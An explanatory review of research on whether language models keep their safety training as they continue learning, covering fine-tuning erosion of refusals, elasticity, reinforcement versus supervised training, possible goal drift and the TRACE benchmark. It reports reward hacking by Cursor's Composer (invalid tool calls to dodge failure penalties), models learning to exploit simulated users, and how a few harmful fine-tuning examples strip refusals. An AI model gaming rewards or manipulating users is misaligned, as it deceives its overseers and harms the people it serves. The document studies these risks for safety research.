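# Testing whether language models stay safe as they keep learning: benchmarks and experiment designs

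## How language models keep learning, and how safety training can be lost

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. Developers usually finish adjusting the weights before they release the model, but some systems keep learning afterwards, through further changes to the weights or through notes that they store and reread. A continual learner is a model or system whose behaviour keeps changing with experience after its first release. These changes complicate safety testing, because a system that passed its tests may behave differently six months later. Safety retention is the extent to which the released model's safety behaviour survives later learning.

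### What safety training does

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, divides training into three stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights on a huge body of text so that each actual next token becomes more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning then trains the same weights on instructions paired with good responses. The last stage, alignment, uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. One common method trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, limiting how much each step can change the language model. Another method uses no reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

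In safety training, developers show the model harmful requests, such as a request for malware, paired with refusals, or they reward it for refusing. This makes the model far more likely to refuse such requests. A company may also put filters around the model, but the network itself contains no protected list of forbidden topics. The same weights carry both the model's refusals and its skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imagined coding assistant to argue that if learning from users can overwrite the assistant's old programming knowledge, it can also overwrite its refusals.

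### Fine-tuning, forgetting and three remedies

Fine-tuning can mean the middle stage of training, but it can also mean training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, which anyone with access to the model can do. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The model multiplies by W + BA instead of the original weight matrix W, and training adjusts only the thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total.

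*Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article in Transformer, compares such an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. The comparison fits how adapters are stored, since removing one restores the original model exactly. But it could mislead readers about safety, because the model uses an attached adapter for every answer. An adapter trained on customer emails can therefore also change how the model responds to a request for malware.

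Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp fall in a network's performance on earlier tasks when it trains on new ones. It happens because ordinary training lowers the error on the latest task alone, rather than the total error across all the tasks the model has learned. Training changes whichever weights help with the new task, including weights that older behaviour depends on. Refusing harmful requests can be seen as one of these earlier tasks.

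Researchers have three classic remedies, and Chen and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new training, so that training also reduces error on the old tasks. It is the most direct remedy, but the developer has to keep the old data, which takes storage and may raise privacy problems.

A different approach penalises changes to important weights. The developer estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and then minimises a sum such as

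new-task error + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* its value before the new training, Fᵢ its estimated importance, and λ the overall strength of the penalty. A weight with a large F is expensive to move. This needs no stored examples, though it depends on the importance estimates being right.

Separate modules avoid the conflict by freezing the old weights and giving each new task its own parameters. This can reduce forgetting almost to zero, but the model grows, answers may take slightly longer, and what the model learns on one task helps less with the next.

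All three methods protect only the earlier behaviour that the developer thought to include. For example, replaying old translation exercises may preserve translation ability very well but do little to preserve refusals.

### Four levels of learning

Systems can also learn without changing their weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) classifies AI systems by where they store new information. It starts with the frozen system, which handles each query independently of the others. For example, a simple translation tool has the same range of possible translations for a given sentence, regardless of who asks or what they asked before.

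The lowest level of actual learning takes place within a session. If a user tells a chatbot to keep its answers under fifty words, it does so for the rest of the conversation but not in the next one. Storage-based learning lasts longer, because the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. A chatbot that notes a user's nut allergy in March can leave almonds out of a recipe in April. At the highest level, experience after release changes the weights or other parameters. For example, a code-completion tool retrains on the suggestions programmers accepted and then offers fewer of the kind they rejected. A product can combine several of these levels.

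At any moment the system has an internal state z, which covers its earlier inputs and outputs, its memories and its weights. It draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). Unlike in a frozen system, z changes as a system learns, so the distribution of answers to the same question can change too. A safety test on release day samples behaviour at only one value of z, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow a system's trajectory, the path of its behaviour over many updates.

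Experimenters need to know which level is at work, partly because bad changes are easier to undo at some levels than at others. One can close a session to clear what the system learned in it, or delete a harmful note. For weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably. A developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the system after a given update), but that discards everything useful the model has learned since. Confusing the levels can also lead readers to misinterpret published results. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* points out that the first version of the benchmark Continual Learning Bench tested retained conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, but no method that updates weights. A high score on that version is therefore not evidence that a model can take in new training without forgetting.

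Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count one-off fine-tuning by a customer or the release of a new version as continual learning, since neither involves continuous, autonomous adaptation. A long series of versions, each trained on data from people's use of the previous one, is harder to classify. It fits the broader definition of a continual learner given above, and it is also how learning from users has reached a commercial product.

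### The 2023 finding on harmless data

The best-known early evidence that ordinary training can weaken refusals comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on widely used public datasets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday instructions and answers. LLaVA-Instruct concerns images, and they used it only with Llama. Each run made a single pass through the data, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

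To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that received a 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
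| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) before and after each training run, so a change of prompt cannot explain the difference. Harmless data weakened the refusals without removing them. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Five passes over ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

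With Llama and Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally caused a greater loss of safety, so the result depends on the training settings as well as the dataset. More passes through the data did not steadily raise the harmfulness rate. The paper suggests that an overfitted model may become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where the models were less safe, which an average over all eleven categories would hide.

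Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes but do not decide between them. The models may have forgotten their safety training, or training purely for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. They also tested a remedy, mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate was 31.8% without these examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The refusals clearly helped, but using 1,000 instead of 250 made no visible difference, and the rate stayed well above the original 5.5%.

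Later studies confirmed that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals in other models too. The 2023 numbers come from two models, now far out of date, that were tested on direct requests for harmful help after one round of training.

### Plain and engineered learning

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot and trains it every week on that week's customer chats. The chats form a stream, the ordered sequence of data the model learns from, and each week's training is an update. In the simplest arrangement, the company trains on refund questions one week and delivery questions the next, and deploys each new checkpoint immediately. This is plain sequential fine-tuning, which trains a model on one task after another without any measure to protect its earlier behaviour.

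A more careful company would first remove the chats in which a customer talked the bot into giving dangerous dosage advice. It would mix refusals and other safety examples into each week's data, and limit how far one update can move the weights. Before customers saw the new checkpoint, the company would test it against a reference model, normally the one it first released, and hold back any update that failed. Those tests and the rule for acting on them form a release gate. A system with all these protections is an engineered continual learner.

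The main runs by Qi and colleagues amount to a single plain update, and their mixed-data runs add one of several protections. Whether such experiments can support conclusions about engineered systems needs separate discussion.

### Learning after release in late 2026

Learning through memory is already common. Pacchiardi and colleagues give two examples: ChatGPT's memory across sessions and files of reusable instructions for AI agents. Anthropic added memory to Claude in 2025. Transformer describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model consults while its weights stay the same.

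The coding company Cursor is the clearest public case of frequent retraining on user data. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains its code-completion model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In a simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing none. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 0.25. The model therefore learns not to show suggestions with a lower chance of acceptance. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

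By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs the new checkpoint through test suites before release. These tests are a kind of release gate, but the account names only one suite, Cursor's own coding benchmark, and mentions no safety test.

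Cursor also describes two problems that arose in training. It at first discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Cursor corrected the reward both times.

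Neither episode involved a loss of refusals, but the same process could plausibly cause one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers a thought experiment, without measurements, in which users object when a model refuses them, and most of these users have legitimate reasons. A model that trains on user satisfaction would gradually learn to comply. Refusals could weaken this way without any forgetting, because the reward favours compliance.

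It is unclear from the following accounts whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes user feedback shaping the data for the next round of training, after the release of Composer 2.5 in May. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and had trained its new model, Grok 4.5, alongside it. By November, most demonstrations on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, showed Grok 4.7.

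Even that cycle changed the weights between checkpoints, not during a conversation. Accounts from the first half of 2026 agree that the weights of the most capable general models, often called frontier models, did not change while the models were in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Transformer both reported this in January, as did Lawfare by February and the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* by June. Grok's move from 4.5 to 4.7 looks like the usual pattern of numbered releases, although a version number cannot show what a company does between releases.

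Research models go further. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core, and the module changes its own weights as surprising information arrives. In Nested Learning, a later Google design, some layers of a network change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, the model built on it, has between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Google tested how well HOPE kept old memories, but the tests didn't show whether it could pick up new skills in real use.

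## Deciding what claim the experiment should test

Before designing an experiment on whether a continual learner stays safe, one has to decide what "stays safe" means. It could mean any of these four claims, in rising order of strength:

1. The retention claim: the model's refusals survive a fixed set of updates.
2. The method claim: a given training method preserves safety on streams that its designers did not tune it on.
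3. The process claim: the developer's whole process, including the release gate, stops harmful updates from reaching users.
4. The open-ended claim: the system's goals and dispositions stay acceptable wherever its experience leads.

### What each claim would let a developer do

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot still refuses harmful requests after twelve weekly updates. That result supports the retention claim. Judging only by the kinds of request tested, the company can reasonably keep the twelfth checkpoint in service, but it would still have to test the thirteenth.

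The method claim would let the company use the same training recipe on a new product without repeating the whole study. It has to be tested on streams that weren't used to choose the recipe's settings, and the number of these streams matters more than the number of test questions. If a method preserves refusals on all ten of ten independently chosen streams, it could still fail on as many as 26% of streams in general, at 95% confidence.

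The process claim would let the company release updates without a person examining each one. The training method doesn't have to be perfect, because the gate can catch its failures, but the gate will miss some, and more frequent updates mean more misses. Suppose 1% of updates are harmful and the gate stops 95% of those. A harmful update would reach users about every 38 years if the company released updates weekly, but about every 14 months if it released one every five hours, as in the cycle Cursor described in March 2026.

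The open-ended claim would let a developer leave the system to learn unattended. A single trajectory that ends badly would refute it, but no experiment can establish it. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain why using an idea from dynamical systems. A system may have several attractors, which are states it settles into, and trajectories that start near one may never reveal the others. Even if every trajectory in a test environment ends well, some rare sequence of inputs could still lead to a different attractor.

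*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a formal version of the problem. The possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at stage t the tester checks inputs 0 to t. The paper constructs a series of systems, each computed from the last, that behave correctly on every input in the current test and wrongly on the next one, so each system passes its test despite having a fault. This is a worst case, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such a series. However, the proof does rule out a general guarantee based on passing a growing list of tests. An experimenter can make the open-ended claim testable only by narrowing it, for example to the trajectories that a year of ordinary customer chats would produce.

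### The case that erosion carries over

The 2023 results on harmless data, like most evidence of lost safety training, come from plain fine-tuning. One argument for applying them to engineered continual learners is that both kinds of system change the same weights by the same operation. Let g_new be the gradient of the error on the new task, meaning the direction in which a change of weights would raise that error fastest, and let g_safe be the gradient of the error on safety examples. Training takes a small step of size η against g_new, which changes the safety error by about

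−η (g_safe · g_new)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the safety error falls. If they point in opposing directions, it rises, and nothing in the new data pushes back. Replay adds safety examples with some weight λ, and the change becomes

−η (g_safe · g_new + λ |g_safe|²)

The added term always lowers the safety error, so enough replay can outweigh the conflict. But the conflict remains for any behaviour that the replayed examples leave out, such as the chatbot's caution about drug doses.

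Learning can also undermine a refusal without overwriting it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that safety training attaches behaviour to the model's current concepts, such as what counts as deception or harm. If later learning changes how the model classifies a request, the model may no longer refuse it. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan argues more broadly that many alignment techniques assume a single, unchanging base model.

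### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. It calls this tendency elasticity and derives it from the link between prediction and data compression.

A model that predicts text can also compress it. A token the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token it gave a probability of 1/8 takes three. Lowering the training error is therefore the same as compressing the training data better. Ji and colleagues picture a dataset as a tree whose branches are the possible continuations of a text, each weighted by how common it is. A model of limited size can capture only the top layers of the tree. When it learns from several datasets together, each branch's weight is the average of its weights in those datasets, in proportion to their sizes, so the largest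 dataset dominates.

Suppose a model is trained on a huge pre-training set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂ and a still smaller set of new data D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older sets less well. According to the theorem, its compression of D₂ worsens roughly k times as fast as its compression of D₁, where k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. With a trillion tokens of pre-training data and a billion of alignment data, k would be 1,000. Ji and colleagues compare the two older sets to springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and the smaller dataset acts like the weaker spring.

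The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all three sets together, whereas plain fine-tuning uses only the new one. It also assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory. Even if the theorem holds, replaying safety data might help, since it in effect enlarges D₂ and lowers k.

They looked for two signs of elasticity. To test whether models resist alignment, they fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved successive checkpoints. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower training error in all 27 comparisons, but the margin varied from large (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is indirect evidence of resistance, because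 the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

To test whether models rebound, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models (they tested 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pre-training. If that pattern continued to frontier scale, erosion would become a bigger problem as models grew. But the second round of training used deliberately unsafe answers, so it resembles an attack more than routine learning from a week of refund questions.

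### The case that it does not

The opposing argument is that these experiments left out most of what an engineered learner has. Ji and colleagues used small models and supervised training on one narrow dataset at a time. They did not filter the new data, replay safety examples alongside it or test each checkpoint before release, so their results show what happens when nobody tries to prevent the loss of safety.

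The kind of training also matters. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Cursor's models learned from their users in roughly this way.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised training make a model forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on older tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply when the new task was maths.

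The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this by the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The sum runs over possible answers y, and they averaged it over inputs x from the new task. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. A curve fitted to this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition task and 71% in the language models. Measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% in the toy task. A learner engineered to limit weight changes may therefore limit forgetting less than its developer expects.

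Learning from its own answers tends to keep a model close to where it started. Suppose a model answers correctly in one style 60% of the time, correctly in another style 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. If training rewards any correct answer, the wrong 30% is split between the two correct styles in proportion, giving about 86% and 14%. A supervised dataset written entirely in the rarer style would change the model much more, because it would push the model towards using that style every time. But supervised data can also be chosen to keep the change small. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on correct labels that stayed as close as possible to the original model, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

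None of their tests of older abilities measured refusals, and they say that the pattern at frontier scale is unknown.

### Later tests on safety

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and included two safety datasets. Reinforcement learning again caused no noticeable drop in older abilities, but the paper's main measure averages safety with maths and other tasks, so it could hide a loss of safety. Supervised training, which takes less compute, caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers before each pass through the data. Generating them only once at the start was not enough.

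*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 1,400 harmful prompts before and after reinforcement learning on maths or code, where a program can check the answer. The share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average, whereas it rose by 25 points in models given supervised training.

The average makes reinforcement learning look safer than it was for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the safest starting model. Two of the four starting models were base versions, without the instruction training in which developers usually teach refusals, and one of these gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest prompt set before any further training. On the same prompts, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning, with little change on four smaller sets. Two supervised models built from it reached 27.5%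 and 50.3%, but they also learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

Cho and colleagues' theory suggests when reinforcement learning would damage safety. Let s be the safety of a response and w a weight that increases with its reward. In their model, training changes average safety by

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are over the original model's responses. If reward is unrelated to safety, as it might be in maths, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. If unsafe responses earn more reward, it is negative and safety falls.

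Training a model to win users' approval can make it harmful. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users. Half of these users wanted short-sighted answers, such as a 23-year-old who asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin. Larger models exploited such users less when playing a therapist (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84), but were more harmful when giving general advice (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). Larger models therefore do not reliably stay safer as they learn, which weakens the objection that earlier experiments used small models.

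Most of the safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked did not predict which models would learn to cause harm. They did find that on-policy training gives some protection, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never produces. That protection is limited when someone designs the reward to cause harm, and the model can then lose its safety training while keeping its skills. *Bait* (2026) found that such rewards do more damage than supervised training on harmful examples, and reports that several concurrent studies agree.

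Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs seems to cause less forgetting, but its effect on safety depends heavily on the reward. The experiments by Shenfeld, Chen, Cho, Eshuijs and their colleagues each tested training on a single task or environment, so they provide little evidence about losses that build up over a long training stream.

### How a system's goals might change

A system could still refuse every request it used to refuse and yet acquire goals its developer did not intend. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (June 2026), from a sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and co-authors, describes three ways this might happen.

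Before release, a developer can choose training tasks with alignment in mind and remove those that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed system learns from whatever job it has. Subramani, Arike and co-authors compare such a system to workers who are rewarded for billable hours and may become less honest about how they spend their time. They also cite an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

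Reflection could change goals too. A system might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless, and rank one above the other. It might also come to treat its values as special cases of one simpler value, as a utilitarian reduces many moral intuitions to maximising welfare. A continual learner can store such conclusions and keep acting on them. The post says that several other researchers disagree with its account of what would trigger this process.

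Goals could then spread between instances (separate running copies of a system) that share memories or weight updates. Coding agents that share an instruction file already have a simple channel for this. A goal of gaining long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because an instance with that goal would have a reason to pass it on.

The evidence for these three routes is mostly argument and analogy so far. Subramani, Arike and co-authors consider the risk much more severe when updates can move a system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer tested, and when people cannot read what it has learned.

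Their post also describes possible benefits. If a system behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation, its developer could quickly retrain it, and this may fix the problem more robustly than rewording the system prompt. Readable memories would give monitors more to examine, and a system that remembers its past actions could explain them better, provided it is honest. The post warns that a method good at teaching new skills may not be good at teaching alignment. An experiment could test the claim about quicker correction by introducing a specific fault, counting the updates needed to repair it, and checking what else changes.

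Regular training in good character during deployment might limit all these changes. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same sequence, calls for character training much harder to override, even by direct fine-tuning of the weights. The claim that such training works on unfamiliar streams is an example of the method claim.

### What would tell the two positions apart

The two positions predict different results from the same experiment. The experiment trains two copies of a released model on the same long stream, one by plain sequential fine-tuning and the other with the full set of safeguards. It compares them at points where they have learned the new material equally well, because a model can avoid forgetting simply by not learning.

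If erosion carries over, the engineered run should lose safety more slowly than the plain one but keep losing it as updates accumulate. The loss should be clearest in behaviours that the replayed safety examples did not cover, and elasticity predicts that it will be worse in larger models. If erosion does not carry over, safety should stay level even for those behaviours, and on streams that nobody used to tune the method. The test is fair only if the plain run loses some safety, because otherwise the stream may have been too mild to erode safety in either run.

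The experimenter should also keep and test the updates that the gate rejects. If the released checkpoints stay safe only because the gate rejects many bad updates, the result supports the process claim but not the method claim.

A further comparison would keep the safeguards the same and change the reward from one that a program can check to one based on users' approval. If the model stays safe only with the checkable reward, the encouraging results from maths and code do not extend to products that learn from users' approval.

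## Running the TRACE benchmark and reading its safety result

To compare plain and engineered learning, different teams need a stream of updates that they can all run in the same way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, built one from eight existing datasets and proposed a score for how much safety a model loses as it trains on them. The five models they tested are long out of date, but researchers were still using the stream in 2026. *TRACE* concluded that training on the eight tasks left safety largely intact. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, mostly for reasons that could affect any test of safety retention.

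### The eight tasks and the four methods

Wang and colleagues looked for datasets that were difficult, varied and unlikely to have featured in the models' earlier training. They drew 5,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples from each, and trained the models in this order:

| Task | What the model has to do | Score | Passes through the data (full / LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. C-STANCE | Judge whether a Chinese social media post supports a given target, opposes it or is neutral | Accuracy | 1 / 5 |
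| 2. FOMC | Classify central bank statements as hawkish (favouring higher interest rates), dovish or neutral | Accuracy | 1 / 3 |
| 3. MeetingBank | Summarise a city council meeting | ROUGE-L (overlap with a reference summary) | 5 / 7 |
| 4. Py150 | Write the next line of a Python program | Edit similarity | 5 / 5 |
| 5. ScienceQA | Answer school science questions | Accuracy | 1 / 3 |
| 6. NumGLUE-cm | Solve arithmetic problems that need everyday knowledge | Accuracy | 5 / 5 |
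| 7. NumGLUE-ds | Solve arithmetic problems that need specialist knowledge | Accuracy | 5 / 5 |
| 8. 20Minuten | Simplify a German news article | SARI (a score for text simplification) | 5 / 7 |

The starting models were Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna-V1.5, each in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, and the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2. All five had already learned to follow instructions.

Two of the four methods were plain sequential fine-tuning, one adjusting every weight and the other training only a LoRA adapter. The third, replay, also adjusted every weight but mixed in 10% of the data from earlier tasks, plus examples from LIMA, a set of general questions with good answers. LIMA's questions come mostly from online forums, so this was not replay of safety training. The fourth, in-context learning, changed no weights and put six solved examples of a task in the prompt.

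At 128 examples per step, full fine-tuning takes about 1,100 steps for the whole stream. The LoRA runs took about 1,560 steps, at ten times the learning rate (0.0001 instead of 0.00001). TRACE is therefore a poor basis for saying that either method inherently forgets more.

### Scores on the tasks

The experimenter saves a checkpoint after each task and tests it on every task so far. Let R(t, i) be the score on task i after training on task t. Overall performance is the average score at that point:

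OPₜ = (1/t) Σ R(t, i), for i from 1 to t

Backward transfer is the average change in scores on earlier tasks caused by learning later ones:

BWTₜ = (1/(t − 1)) Σ [R(t, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to t − 1

Wang and colleagues print this second formula with t in place of t − 1, but their published scores match t − 1. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the changes on the seven earlier tasks add up to −57.8 points. Dividing by 7 gives their reported −8.3, while dividing by 8 would give −7.2.

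Each cell below shows overall performance after all eight tasks, with backward transfer in brackets.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Baichuan 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 38.9 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 44.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 48.7 (−8.3) | 49.9 (−7.0) | 49.2 (−8.4) | 51.7 (−5.9) | 43.4 (−15.4) |
| LoRA | 12.7 (−45.7) | 28.0 (−36.5) | 33.4 (−23.7) | 31.6 (−28.4) | 43.8 (−9.0) |
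| Replay | 55.5 (+2.6) | 56.6 (+0.4) | 55.3 (+0.2) | 56.9 (+0.6) | 51.7 (+1.1) |

Replay did best for every model, and its backward transfer was slightly positive, so later training did no net harm to the earlier tasks.

Some of the forgetting in the other runs was probably not a loss of skill. With full fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 65.8% on FOMC after the fourth task, 0% after ScienceQA, and 59.5% one task later. The other four models also fell to 3% or less after ScienceQA and then recovered. The task after ScienceQA was arithmetic, which is unlikely to have retaught the models central bank language. More likely, they had kept answering in the style of ScienceQA, and the scoring marked those answers wrong. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE's official scoring of such tasks as a strict match between the model's output and the correct answer.

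Task order therefore matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in a different order that ended with ScienceQA, and its overall performance was 32.9 instead of 48.7. FOMC and C-STANCE both finished on 0%. If those two had kept their scores from one task earlier, the average would have been about 46, so most of the gap comes from training on ScienceQA last. A safety test run only at the end of a stream could also mislead, because its result might mostly reflect the last task.

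### General ability, and a mismatch in the abstract

TRACE adds three measures of what the model could do before the stream began: the General Ability Delta, the Instruction Following Delta and the Safety Delta. All have the same form:

Δₜ = (1/M) Σ [R(t, i) − R(0, i)], for i from 1 to M

Here i runs over M test sets outside the training stream, and R(0, i) is the starting model's score on test set i.

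Wang and colleagues measured general ability with six test sets. After full fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a General Ability Delta of only −2.58, because gains on some sets offset most of the large losses on others in the average. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 26.1% to 3.5%, and its general reasoning score fell from 40.2% to 30.1%. Its scores rose by 9.8 points in multilingual question answering and 7.3 in reading comprehension.

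The most quoted number from TRACE is the fall in the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's maths score. Wang and colleagues report a fall from 28.8% to 2% in the abstract, but from 43.14% to 2.12% in their results table. The detailed results in the appendix match the table. The model's General Ability Delta of −13.32 also fits the table, because a starting score of 28.8% would have made it about −10.9. The larger fall, of 41 points, is therefore the better one to cite.

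Replay did not prevent this loss. Both Llama models scored about 3% on maths after replay, even though their backward transfer was positive. The stream's arithmetic tasks may have contributed, because their training answers are numbers with no working. Wang and colleagues noticed that reasoning scores rose after ScienceQA, where the answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. They then had GPT-4 write out the reasoning for 500 examples per task and trained on those. Maths scores ended 12.7 points higher than with ordinary full fine-tuning. They give no safety results for this variant.

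Instruction following also got worse. GPT-4 rated the fully fine-tuned model's answers less helpful than the original model's 58% of the time and more helpful 12% of the time.

### A Safety Delta by hand

Suppose the pharmacy chain tests its chatbot on three sets of harmful requests. The chatbot's score on each set is the percentage of requests it handles safely.

| Test set | Released model | After eight updates | Change |
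|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful speech | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Malware | 96 | 84 | −12 |
| Dangerous dosage advice | 90 | 93 | +3 |

The Safety Delta is (0 − 12 + 3) / 3 = −3. The company should also report the three changes separately, because the average doesn't show that unsafe answers about malware quadrupled, from 4% to 16%. Each set counts equally in the average, whether it has 50 prompts or 5,000. Higher scores must also mean greater safety. Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with, rises as safety falls, so the sign of any change in it must be reversed.

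Wang and colleagues defined this measure but never calculated it. They took a win rate as a substitute.

### How TRACE tested safety

The safety test used CoNa, a set of 178 prompts that ask for hateful speech. Wang and colleagues ran it on the two Llama models, though their chart shows only the larger one. For each prompt, GPT-4 compared an answer from the original model with one from the trained model and chose the less harmful or called a tie. It judged every pair twice with the order swapped, since order can sway a judge. Most verdicts were ties, and Wang and colleagues concluded that safety was "largely unaffected by continual learning on general tasks".

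The result supports a narrow version of the retention claim, for blunt requests for hateful speech after one particular stream. The original Llama-2-Chat models refuse nearly all direct harmful requests, so if training had destroyed their refusals, GPT-4 would have preferred the original in a large share of the comparisons.

TRACE's safety result is weak evidence about other kinds of harm. CoNa does not cover malware or fraud, for example, where Qi and colleagues consistently found that fine-tuned models were less safe. They also found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca made it refuse fewer harmful requests. This need not contradict the TRACE result, because Alpaca trains a model to answer all sorts of requests in full, whereas most of TRACE's tasks call for an option letter, a number or a summary. Later studies of repeated fine-tuning did find that safety eroded.

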